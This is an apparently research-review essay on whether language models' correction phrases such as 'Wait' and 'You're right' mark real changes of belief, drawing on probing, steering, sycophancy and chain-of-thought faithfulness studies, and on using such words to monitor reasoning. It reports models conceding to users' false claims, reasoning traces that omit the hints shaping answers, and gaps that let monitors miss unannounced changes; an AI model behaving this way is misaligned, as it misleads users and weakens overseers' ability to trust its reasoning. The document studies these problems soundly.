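One of Yang and Jia's results complicates their conclusion. They trained another probe on Llama's answers to the same kind of question, and it classified the answers as correct or incorrect with 82 percent accuracy. The activations apparently contained information about errors that the first probes didn't detect, so the model may have had the information and not used it. However, the researchers had supplied some of the correct answers in their dataset, and the second probe may partly have learned to distinguish supplied answers from ones the model had produced.

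### Two routes from belief to retraction

To test causation, Yang and Jia computed a difference-in-means direction from the trivia and science answers and added it only at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "wrong" made all three small models retract more than 70 percent of their answers, and steering towards "correct" brought the rate close to zero. On the birthplace questions, Llama, when steered towards "wrong", retracted 93 percent of its wrong answers and about 87 percent of its correct ones, so its retractions followed the altered internal state whether or not the answer was correct.

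The direction may also promote negative words directly. When the researchers doubled the steering strength, OLMo often wrote "Nope" straight after the answer, and when they steered Llama at more layers, it wrote "nor". They chose milder settings by hand to avoid this. At those settings, they found that steering changed retraction in two ways.

The first route is continued generation. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74 percent of its answers to the birthplace questions, which left no room for a retraction. Steering towards "wrong" cut that figure to 0.2 percent, and steering towards "correct" raised it to 99 percent. When the model continued, it tended to add details such as a birthplace, which could expose the conflict. Appending "is" to the answer raised recall from 26 to 57 percent, much as an added "Wait" can lead a model to recheck. But appending "is" made no difference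 on the questions about children. Qwen seldom stopped after an answer even without steering, so early stopping can't explain most of its missed errors.

The second route is through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention head computes

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}w_{ti}\,v_i$$

where the weight $w_{ti}$ sets how much token $t$ takes from token $i$, and the value vector $v_i$ is the information it takes. Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the values from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" appended, copying weights from selected heads raised Llama's recall on the birthplace questions from 57 to 59 percent. Copying the values at the answer's last token raised it to 98 percent, about as high as full steering did. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing what later tokens read from the answer, rather than how closely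 they attend to it. On the other questions, the values accounted for only part of the effect, raising recall from 14 to 56 percent, compared with 82 percent for full steering.

The link between belief and retraction persisted after further training. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On the birthplace questions, recall rose to 85 percent and precision fell to 78 percent. The original direction still controlled retraction, and the original probes tracked the truth more closely than before. The training had apparently changed the model's assessment of its answers as well as its phrasing.

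The evidence from mathematics is weaker. Of 188 solutions that had ended in wrong answers, steering towards "wrong" around the first error produced a correct answer in 38 percent. But steering towards "correct" also did so in 18 percent, so part of the improvement may come from simply disturbing the activations.

Yang and Jia make a good case that retraction reflects an internal assessment. They defined the assessment without using any retractions, found that it predicted retraction, and showed that changing it changed how often the models retracted. But they measured it only once, after the answer, so their experiments don't show that it had changed before the retraction. They also sampled the answers at random, so a model may have given some of them a low probability from the start. Retracting such an answer would be more like correcting a slip of the tongue than changing an opinion.

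### Disowning a planted word

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when it disowns something it has apparently said. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, the model normally replied that it was an accident.

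The model could reach that reply by working out from the conversation that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by checking what it had been about to say. To distinguish between these, Lindsey added a vector for the concept "bread" to the activations over the original sentence, before the planted word. The model then disowned the word less often. It sometimes said the word was intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

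Lindsey ran the test on 50 sentence-word pairs, with two controls. The first injected the concept of an unrelated word to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The second injected the matching concept after the planted word, during the question about intention, and did not similarly reduce the apologies. The model therefore seems to rely partly on a record of what it was going to say, which a researcher can falsify.

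The paper reports apology rates only in charts. The effect was significant only in a limited range of layers, slightly past the middle of the model. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to some extent. The paper's success rate of about 20 percent comes from a different test, in which the model had to notice and name an injected concept.

The apology is therefore more than a stock phrase, at least in these models. But the model never chose "bread", so it had no belief in that answer to revise. Lindsey also warns that the experiments used few prompt wordings, that models never encounter injected concepts in training, and that the vectors may carry meanings besides the intended concept.

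The wording of a prompt can make a large difference to whether a model reports tampering. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models detect planted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected less of it when the question didn't describe the technique. *Latent Introspection* found that a model's text could deny an earlier injection while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points. A model's statement about its own state can therefore be wrong even when it depends on that state.

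### When a user objects

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views, even mistaken ones. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly explains that rainbows don't require sunlight, since any sufficiently bright light can produce one. The user says they had always learned otherwise and asks if the model is sure. The model replies, "You are right: rainbows are only formed by sunlight."

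In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their first answer 4 to 11 percent of the time when the user only asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 percent of the time when the user asserted something false.

An ideal test of these concessions would measure the model's belief before the user objects and again after the model writes "You're right". The closest experiments require the model to give only an answer, so it never writes the phrase. They can show what happens to a belief when a user objects, but not whether the phrase marks the change, and their results are mixed.

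Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that a model's confidence does change, and by more than it should. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from the logits of the two options. They then made up a second language model with a stated accuracy and told Gemma that this model had chosen the other option.

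If the model's confidence in its choice is $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

$$p'=\frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p+a\,(1-p)}$$

For example, if a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63 percent and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule allows. In the example, a drop that large would leave the model about 37 percent confident, and it would switch. An adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should not affect the model's confidence, but Gemma switched half the time even when it had been 77 percent confident.

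After opposing advice, the model switched its answer in 39 percent of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 85 percent when that answer was hidden. Even when the answer was visible, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had, once the researchers had corrected for the confidence the model gained from seeing it. A real chat normally shows the earlier answer, so the results with the answer visible are more relevant.

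These count as belief shifts by the forced-answer measure. But after an objection, the probability of an answer reflects both the model's confidence in that answer and its tendency to go along with the objector, and the measure can't separate the two.

### Adopting an answer without rating it true

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took several measurements from the same conversations. After a model answered a factual question, Tran asked it to answer again, agreed with it, or challenged it and proposed either a correct or a wrong answer. For one of the measurements, Tran asked the model whether its current answer was true and recorded the probability of "true".

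For Qwen2.5-7B, that probability fell by an average of 0.85 when the user got the model to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Since a probability can't exceed 1, it ended at 0.15 or below on average. The same challenges hardly changed it when the user proposed the correct answer, so the challenge alone doesn't explain the fall. The model gave the user's answer while rating it as probably false, which looks like concession without belief revision. Tran measured this on only one model and 200 questions.

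A probe of the model's activations gave a less clear result. Tran trained it to predict whether first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to later answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading fell when the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and rose when it switched the other way. But the reading also rose on 79 of 80 questions when the model repeated a wrong answer, so Tran interprets it as a sign of persistence rather than truth. On questions not used to train the probe, the pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama 3-8B, but it did not hold in four other models.

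Tran's behavioural results are firmer. The message "I think that's wrong" led models to abandon correct answers but rarely to fix wrong ones. Of 81 answers that were still wrong after the question was repeated once, further repetition corrected two, while stating the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 percent. On two of the datasets, 70 to 91 percent of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3-8B repeated the user's wording exactly. Small models that change their answers after an objection have often adopted the answer the user supplied rather than found their own mistake.

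### Where the user's answer enters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the layer at which a user's opinion takes effect. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions and a wrong answer the user claimed to believe, and the models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average. In Llama 3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the early layers. The model favored the user's answer by about layer 19, and its output distribution differed most from the one for the same question without the opinion at about layer 23.

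They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their readings show that the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer when the opinion was present. The user also gave the opinion with the question, before the model answered. The experiment therefore shows an opinion influencing which answer the model forms, rather than a model abandoning an answer it had reached.

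In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found an effect at an earlier layer of the same model. They took a run that included the user's opinion and, one layer at a time, replaced its activations with those from a run without the opinion. This began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, although the model doesn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. Apparently the model processes the opinion first, and the opinion then biases the retrieval. Disabling a small set of early attention heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy when the prompt contained no opinion.

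Chen and colleagues also tested real reversals, in which the model first answered correctly and the user then rejected the answer and named another. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four were. Several of the heads specific to the "Are you sure?" case strongly encoded the original, correct answer, and the team infers that these heads suppress it.

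If so, the model still represents the correct answer while giving a different one. But the first answer is also in the conversation, and an attention head could encode it from there. Encoding that the model answered D doesn't necessarily mean the model believes D is true. All the models in this study had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Pleasing the user or updating on the claim

People sometimes say "You're right" to be polite, and many researchers explain sycophancy similarly, as the result of training that rewards users' approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models mostly treat a user's claim as information and give it too much weight. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions the models had answered correctly.

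A false claim changed the models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said the score depended on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount either way, which counts against the idea that models knowingly give false answers to please a user who will see them. Models could still agree out of a habit acquired in training, even when the user won't see the answer.

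*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also questions the approval account. It finds that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that later training on people's preferences plays a secondary role.

Shapira and colleagues' account may be compatible with Tran's result. Large models may update on a user's claim while a small one merely repeats it, or a model may give the claim enough weight to change its answer but not enough to rate the new answer true. No one has yet taken readings like Tran's from the models Shapira and colleagues tested.

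### Comparing the two kinds of phrase

A concession is weaker evidence of belief revision than an unprompted retraction. When a model writes "You're right" after a user objects, the objection could have produced both the phrase and the new answer without the model detecting any fault in the old one. An unprompted retraction can't be explained this way, because nobody has objected.

A rough calculation suggests that retractions can be much more selective than concessions to a user. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1-8B was about nine times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a correct one. Shapira and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of users' suggestions in a test where half were right and half were wrong. Even if it adopted every correct suggestion, it also adopted at least 56 percent of the wrong ones, so it was at most 1.8 times as likely to agree when the user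 was right as when the user was wrong. Opus 5 adopted only 21 percent of the suggestions, so its agreement could be much more selective. These figures come from different models and tasks, and they measure correctness rather than belief.

A model can also concede after reworking the problem. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates replies that visibly recompute an answer from those that switch without showing any work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated a user's comment as a request to check again. When the user sounded certain, the share of replies with visible work fell to 43 percent and switching without it rose sharply, although most changes were still towards the truth.

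*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a reply is too short for models to finish their reasoning, a single tendency to change their answer produces both corrections and unwarranted concessions. When models have enough room, these become separate tendencies, and corrections become more common than concessions. "You're right" followed by a fresh calculation is therefore better evidence of revision than the same words followed only by the user's answer.

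## Changes of answer that no phrase announces

When Llama 3.1-8B retracted an answer about a politician's birthplace, the answer was usually wrong, but the model did not retract about three-quarters of its wrong answers. Correction markers in reasoning traces could be similarly incomplete. If a model wrote "Wait" at only one belief shift in ten, an overseer who relied on the word would miss the other nine, even if every "Wait" marked a real shift.

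Some changes of answer leave nothing in the text, but others can be visible even without a marker. For example, a trace might give $x=3$ in one line and $x=4$ a few lines later, with no "Wait" between them. A careful reader would notice this change, but a program that searches for markers would miss it.

### Reversals in a model that writes no reasoning

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons without writing. It passes its activations through the same four layers again and again, then gives an answer. If $R$ stands for these layers and $C$ for the layers that produce the output, then

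$$h_i=R(h_{i-1}),\qquad p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation after pass $i$, and $p_i$ is the distribution the model would answer from if it stopped there. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so the output layers learned to work with the activations from any pass. This makes these readings more trustworthy than the logit lens, which applies a model's final calculation to layers whose output never fed directly into it during training.

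Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions, each with the options in 25 random orders, and took a reading after each of 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three consecutive passes and a different option, which became the final answer, later led for at least three. One question stated that starfish aren't fish and asked how to classify them. The model settled on "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

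Reversals occurred in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of these reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent, but their table lists only wrong options as abandoned answers, so one in three is a fairer baseline. The rate is still well above that, which suggests that the model first favours the option that most resembles the question and later overrides that choice.

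Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a reversal. They don't say whether they mean percentage points, but judging by their other figures, they probably don't. The new answer, which by definition was also the final answer, was correct in 52 percent of reversals. Accuracy without a reversal would therefore be about 18 percent if the gap were 34 points, which is worse than guessing, or about 39 percent if the gain were relative. Nearly half of the reversals ended in a wrong answer, and the comparison is between different questions, so it can't show how much the reversals themselves helped.

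The model's readings also took longer to settle when the question was harder. They took 54 percent more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

So a model can favour one answer, drop it and adopt another without writing anything. But Huginn can't write "Wait" while it reasons, so the experiment can't show how often a model that reasons in writing would change its answer without using the word. An ordinary model runs each token through its layers only once, so any further computation has to happen at later tokens, where the text it has written can influence it. Cui and Ye suggest that written reasoning may be "a lossy narration of a search process", but they tested only Huginn.

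### Errors that disappear without comment

A model can make a mistake in its written trace and correct it in a later step without comment. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such corrections in five models without reasoning training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the numbered steps of solutions to mathematics and physics problems. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket $y$ and wrote $y=2\times y$. Two steps later it wrote $y=2\times70=140$, and its final answer was correct.

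The checker flagged at most 0.12 percent of correct solutions to school word problems and at most 2.14 percent of those on the other two benchmarks. Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result because they think the flagged cases probably come from problems the models had memorized. A model can reach a memorized answer despite a faulty line, without revising anything. The banana error may also be a slip in notation, like the wrong colour names in Levelt's recordings.

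These rates are low partly because most correct solutions contain no mistake to fix. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced mistakes into correct solutions to word problems. They increased one important number by 1 or by 101, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Annotators read every continuation that reached the right answer and called the recovery unfaithful if the text did not clearly explain how the model got back to the correct value. The table covers GSM8K, the hardest of the four sets.

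| Model | Recovered, error of 1 → 101 | Share of recoveries with no clear account, error of 1 → 101 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% → 98% | 36% → 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% → 90% | 96% → 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% → 79% | 92% → 91% |

Larger errors made all three models recover more often, but only GPT-4 became more explicit about correcting them. The share of recoveries without a correction marker is probably higher than the table shows, because Yee and colleagues also counted a recovery as faithful if the model just redid the sum or stated the right value.

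In a related test, telling Claude to notice and fix mistakes raised its faithful recoveries on GSM8K from 3 to 16 percent of all responses, while its total recoveries rose only from 70 to 77 percent. Whether a model announces a correction therefore depends partly on the prompt.

The researchers planted the errors, as in Tsui's experiments, so the models may never have believed the wrong numbers. All three models also predate today's reasoning training, which seems to make models announce changes of answer more often. By the end of reinforcement learning, Kou and colleagues' OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" soon after most planted errors.

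### Influences the trace leaves out

A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer without the model mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Earlier experiments, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), showed this with multiple-choice questions. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found it again in Qwen3-8B, then looked for unmentioned influences in harder tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's records.

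They deleted one entry at a time from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability $p_1$ when the entry is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, then at least

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers depended on the entry. For example, if accuracy is 50 percent with the entry and 40 percent without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers needed it. The researchers averaged $R$ over patients for whom the entry clearly helped. It was 19 percent for sex and 24 percent for an entry called "query on thyroxine", yet the traces almost never used either one in their reasoning.

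Bürger and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model had already decided and wrote the trace as a justification by also selecting cases where it had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. They then took traces written without the entry, found the point where the answer settled, and added the entry to the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for the sex entry and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. The entries apparently influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it, rather than the answer at the end.

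These are unmentioned causes, not unannounced belief shifts. The experiment compares two prompts, and a model given the patient's sex may lean towards one diagnosis from the first token and never change. Arcuschin and colleagues' main result has the same limitation. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river is south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat is south of the river. GPT-4o-mini was systematically inconsistent on 13.5 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04 percent. The models' arguments changed from one question to the other, but not partway through a trace.

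An unmentioned hint can still affect the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a trace in which the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which supported the hinted answer. A reader might notice the strained argument, but a search for correction markers would find nothing.

### Alternatives that only the activations show

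A single ordinary word can change which answer a model reaches. Zur, Geiger and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025). At each token of a trace, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish many times from each, and recorded the distribution of final answers.

One question asked for the profit or loss on a book sold at 25.75, given that selling it at 27.50 makes a 10 percent profit. The model correctly worked out that the book cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3 percent profit. It then wrote, "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows". At the word "loss", the distribution over answers moved sharply from "3% profit" towards "3% loss". This is a large belief shift by that measure, but it came from drawing one plausible word rather than another, without the model detecting an error that would prompt a "Wait".

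Zur and colleagues then tested whether the model's activations contain information about these alternatives that the text doesn't. They trained linear probes to predict the distribution of answers at each token from Llama's activations, and others to predict it from Gemma 2 2B's activations as it read the same text. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the real one. Llama's probes scored 0.11 and Gemma's 0.19, while always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations seem to contain some that the text doesn't.

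That conclusion is tentative. The test used ten questions, and the researchers checked the probes on held-out tokens from those same questions, so neighbouring tokens could have made the task easier. Gemma is also the smaller model, and its activations may represent the text less well.

They also tried to steer the model towards "3% profit" from each point in the book trace. Steering worked better where the model still gave that answer a higher probability (correlation 0.57), and it almost stopped working after the word "loss". Successful steering might therefore reveal that another answer is still possible when the text gives no sign of it.

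### How often written traces change their answer

Researchers need to count belief shifts before they can tell how many lack a marker. The forced answers collected by Datta and colleagues provide this count. The table shows the share of traces with at least one lasting change.

| Model | Multiple choice | Numerical answers | Search queries | Choice of tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 77% | 37% | 1% |
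| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27% | 63% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 39% | 87% | 0.4% | 3% |

Many of these changes replace an initial guess rather than reverse a conclusion. The first forced answer comes before any reasoning, so a model that guesses 7 and then calculates 12 has changed its answer by this measure, though a person who did the same would be unlikely to say "Wait".

Scalena and colleagues used a stricter measure, recording a "mid-guess" when the model's forced answer was confident but differed from its final answer. The counts in their appendix imply that 41 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500 contained at least one mid-guess, as did 65 percent on GPQA-Diamond. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only traces where reasoning had clearly helped. For a typical pair of MATH-500 traces on the same problem, 71 percent of the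 mid-guesses found in either trace appeared in both, which suggests that they aren't noise.

They also counted sentences with a word such as "wait" or "but" among their first three words. These sentences were about as common before the model settled on its final answer as afterwards, and no word became more common in all three models or less common in all three. But comparing these two long stretches can't show whether a marker accompanied any particular change of answer.

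D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected a million traces but counted only shifts with a cue word, so their count can't show how often models change their answers without one. They also checked 100 responses without a cue and found no shifts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, roughly half the rate they found for shifts with a cue. People reading the text would also miss any change that left no sign in it.

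### The missing number

None of these studies reports the share of measured belief shifts that a correction marker follows, broken down by model and task. Boppana and colleagues come closest with their finding that R1's reconsiderations on MMLU were about twice as common after a probe shift as elsewhere, but such results changed substantially with the threshold and the length of the window. A simple share would also be too high, because some markers follow shifts by coincidence. If $a$ is the rate after shifts and $b$ the rate elsewhere, the share of shifts with a marker beyond coincidence is roughly

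$$s=\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

For example, if markers appeared in 40 percent of the windows after a shift and in 20 percent of the others, $s$ would be 25 percent.

Existing data could give a better estimate. Scalena and colleagues have released their code and data for three models and four benchmarks, and Boppana and colleagues have published their code and a viewer that shows the readings and labelled inflections for each trace. A researcher could proceed as follows:

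1. Find each point where one named answer gives way to another, counting only answers that the model held confidently for several steps. This would leave out early guesses.
2. Search for correction markers from a few sentences before the change to some distance after it.
3. Measure how often markers appear in stretches of the same length, in the same traces, where the answer stays the same.
4. Calculate $s$ separately for each model and task, and read a sample of the unmarked changes to see whether the text reveals them in some other way.

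The search for markers should use windows of several lengths, because a model's text can state a new answer long after the model has reached it. *Concise-9B* (2026), a report on shortening a model's reasoning, forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found that models would give their final answer long before writing it as a conclusion. With a short window, a change announced late would be counted as unannounced, while a very long window would include many unrelated markers.

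There should be enough cases to estimate the share of traces with a marker near the change of answer. GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500 alone include 1,789 with a confident answer that the model later abandoned. If these traces were independent, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Many of them are attempts at the same problems, so the real margin of error would be wider.

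## Using correction words as a monitoring signal

An overseer can make some use of correction markers without knowing how many belief shifts go unannounced. The simplest proposal is to count the markers in each reasoning trace and look more closely at traces that contain many. An ordinary text search can do this, so it takes almost no compute. By contrast, a probe needs activations, which only someone who runs the model can read, and forced answering requires running the model again at every point of interest. Commercial services also withhold the token probabilities of the reasoning, as Pandey, Raghu and Pandey note in *SELFDOUBT* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate entropy.

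### What one inflection is worth

The rates that Boppana and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU give a rough idea of how informative the words are. The probe was highly confident from start to finish in 215 traces and not in the other 307. Inflections, or stated changes of course, appeared at a rate of 0.020 per step in the first group and 0.045 in the second. Suppose that all traces are equally long, and an overseer picks a step at random and finds an inflection. The odds that the trace is not consistently confident are then

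$$\frac{307}{215}\times\frac{0.045}{0.020}\approx1.43\times2.25\approx3.2$$

Odds of 3.2 to 1 equal a probability of about 76 percent, up from 59 percent before the overseer looked. If the less confident traces held about 72 percent of the steps, as the overall rate of inflections suggests, the probability instead rises from 72 to 85 percent.

A long stretch without inflections is evidence too. If steps are independent, fifty of them without an inflection multiply the odds by

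$$\left(\frac{1-0.045}{1-0.020}\right)^{50}\approx0.27$$

The same arithmetic works for any number of inflections in a trace of fifty steps, starting from 59 percent:

| Inflections in 50 steps | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the trace is not consistently confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 68% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 83% |

A single inflection in a long trace is slightly reassuring, because the less confident traces average more than two in fifty steps. An overseer should therefore look at the rate of inflections, not at whether the trace contains a "Wait". If the overseer inspected every fifty-step trace with three or more inflections, about 88 percent of those traces would belong to the less confident group, but the overseer would miss 61 percent of that group.

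These figures are optimistic because steps are not independent. Suppose inflections always came in runs of three. Each run would then count as one event, so three inflections in a row would provide little more evidence than one, and both groups would have a third as many events. Fifty quiet steps would multiply the odds by about 0.66 instead of 0.27, and the probability would fall only to 48 percent.

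A text search would also count every routine "Wait, let me check", which the labels behind these rates were meant to exclude. A plain word count would probably separate the groups less well, though nobody has published the two rates for one on these traces.

Even with perfect labels, the calculation would detect uncertainty rather than belief revision, because the less confident group can include traces in which the model's belief never changed.

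### Clusters of backtracking

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, found that real backtracking occurs in runs. Its predictors that used only features of the text reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.80. This score, also called AUROC, is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen chunk with backtracking above a randomly chosen chunk without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

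Probes on the activations were better at both recognizing backtracking and predicting that it would start in the next step. Both methods were scored on predicting text that an automated labeller had classed as backtracking. A method could therefore score well by predicting where a model will write something like "Wait", without detecting any change in the model's belief.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, asked whether the arrangement of backtracks reveals which traces are failing. They had Qwen3-8B attempt 60 AIME problems 100 times each, then used the same model with its reasoning mode off to score how strongly each line retracted or reopened earlier work. They counted lines above a chosen score as backtracks and grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into bursts.

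With a moderate threshold on the AIME 2024 problems, 93 to 96 percent of correct traces and almost all wrong ones contained at least one backtrack. The first backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces, after about 2,000 words compared with 3,000 in wrong ones, so an early "Wait" is no reason to expect failure.

Backtracking distinguished correct traces from wrong ones better near the end. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4 to 5 percent of lines were backtracks in correct traces, compared with 21 to 25 percent in wrong ones. Frequent backtracking at that point is probably a sign that the answer is wrong. However, these averages pool easy and hard problems, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the model found the problems.

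Wrong traces also contained more bursts of two or more backtracks, averaging 4.8 against 1.9 for correct traces. But those traces were much longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752. Both ratios are about 2.5, so the number of bursts per word hardly differed. The wrong traces differed mainly in having their bursts later, but an overseer watching a trace in progress can't tell how close it is to the end.

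Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi nevertheless built a rule that works on unfinished traces. At a fixed number of words, it estimates the risk that the trace will fail from the backtracks so far, and discards the trace if that risk is too high. They compared it with a simpler rule that discards every trace longer than that number of words. The table gives accuracy on the traces that each rule kept, for AIME 2024 and 2025. With no rule, accuracy was 73.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 64.5 percent on AIME 2025.

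| Words at the decision | Accuracy, length cutoff | Accuracy, burst rule | Traces the burst rule discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.0% / 6.7% | 73.5% / 64.5% | 21.7% / 27.0% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% / 35.9% | 68.2% / 60.2% | 64.6% / 49.1% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% / 54.4% | 73.9% / 64.1% | 42.7% / 45.2% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% / 71.7% | 79.4% / 69.3% | 26.8% / 35.0% |

The burst rule's apparent large lead at short lengths is misleading. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so 10.0 and 6.7 percent correspond to three and two problems. The averages apparently count a problem as a failure when no trace survives the cutoff. Very short traces are probably correct more often than the average trace, but few problems have any.

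Compared with using no rule, the burst rule didn't improve accuracy at 2,000 words, where it discarded about a quarter of the traces. At 5,000 words, it discarded half or more and lowered accuracy. At 12,000 words, it raised accuracy by five or six points, while the length cutoff raised it by about seven. If the burst rule's averages also count problems with no surviving trace as failures, they understate how well it can work. But as reported, the rule offers an overseer little beyond what trace length already provides.

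The link between bursts and wrong answers appears in more than one model. Wrong traces had more bursts than correct ones in all twelve pairings of a model with a problem set, although the difference was small for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, at 1.05 against 0.77.

### Hedging words and wrong answers

Many overseers would settle for knowing which answers are likely to be wrong. Hard questions produce both correction words and errors, but this matters less for that purpose, because the words still help overseers find the hard questions and check those answers. It is a problem only when they are choosing among several attempts at the same question.

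Studies fairly consistently find more correction and hedging words in incorrect reasoning. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer backtracking keywords in correct traces for every model and benchmark tested. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of how models classify classroom talk, found more words such as "might" and "could" in incorrect reasoning.

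Hedging words often correlate only weakly with accuracy. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, measured the share of sentences with a hedging word in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.24 for R1 on a set of mathematics problems to −0.04 for Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where both models scored about 9 percent. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in accuracy. Some individual words, including "guess" and "stuck", were better signs of error, but no word reliably indicated a correct answer.

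Pandey and colleagues got more out of the text by separating doubt from checking. If a trace contains $h$ expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and $v$ expressions of checking, such as "let me check", their hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\frac{h}{v+1}$$

A higher ratio predicts a wrong answer. Under this scheme, "Wait, let me check" can lower the estimated risk, because it counts as a response to doubt. The researchers tested the ratio on three multiple-choice benchmarks with seven reasoning models, four of which supplied full traces and three only summaries. The table shows the average AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

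| Signal | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Trace length | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.757 | 0.720 |

On full traces, counting correction words did slightly better than sampling ten answers and measuring how much their meanings differed, and it took about a tenth of the computation. Combining the count with the model's stated confidence helped further. But using length instead of the count in that combination did nearly as well on full traces and a little better on summaries. Across all the models, the difference between the two combinations was not statistically significant.

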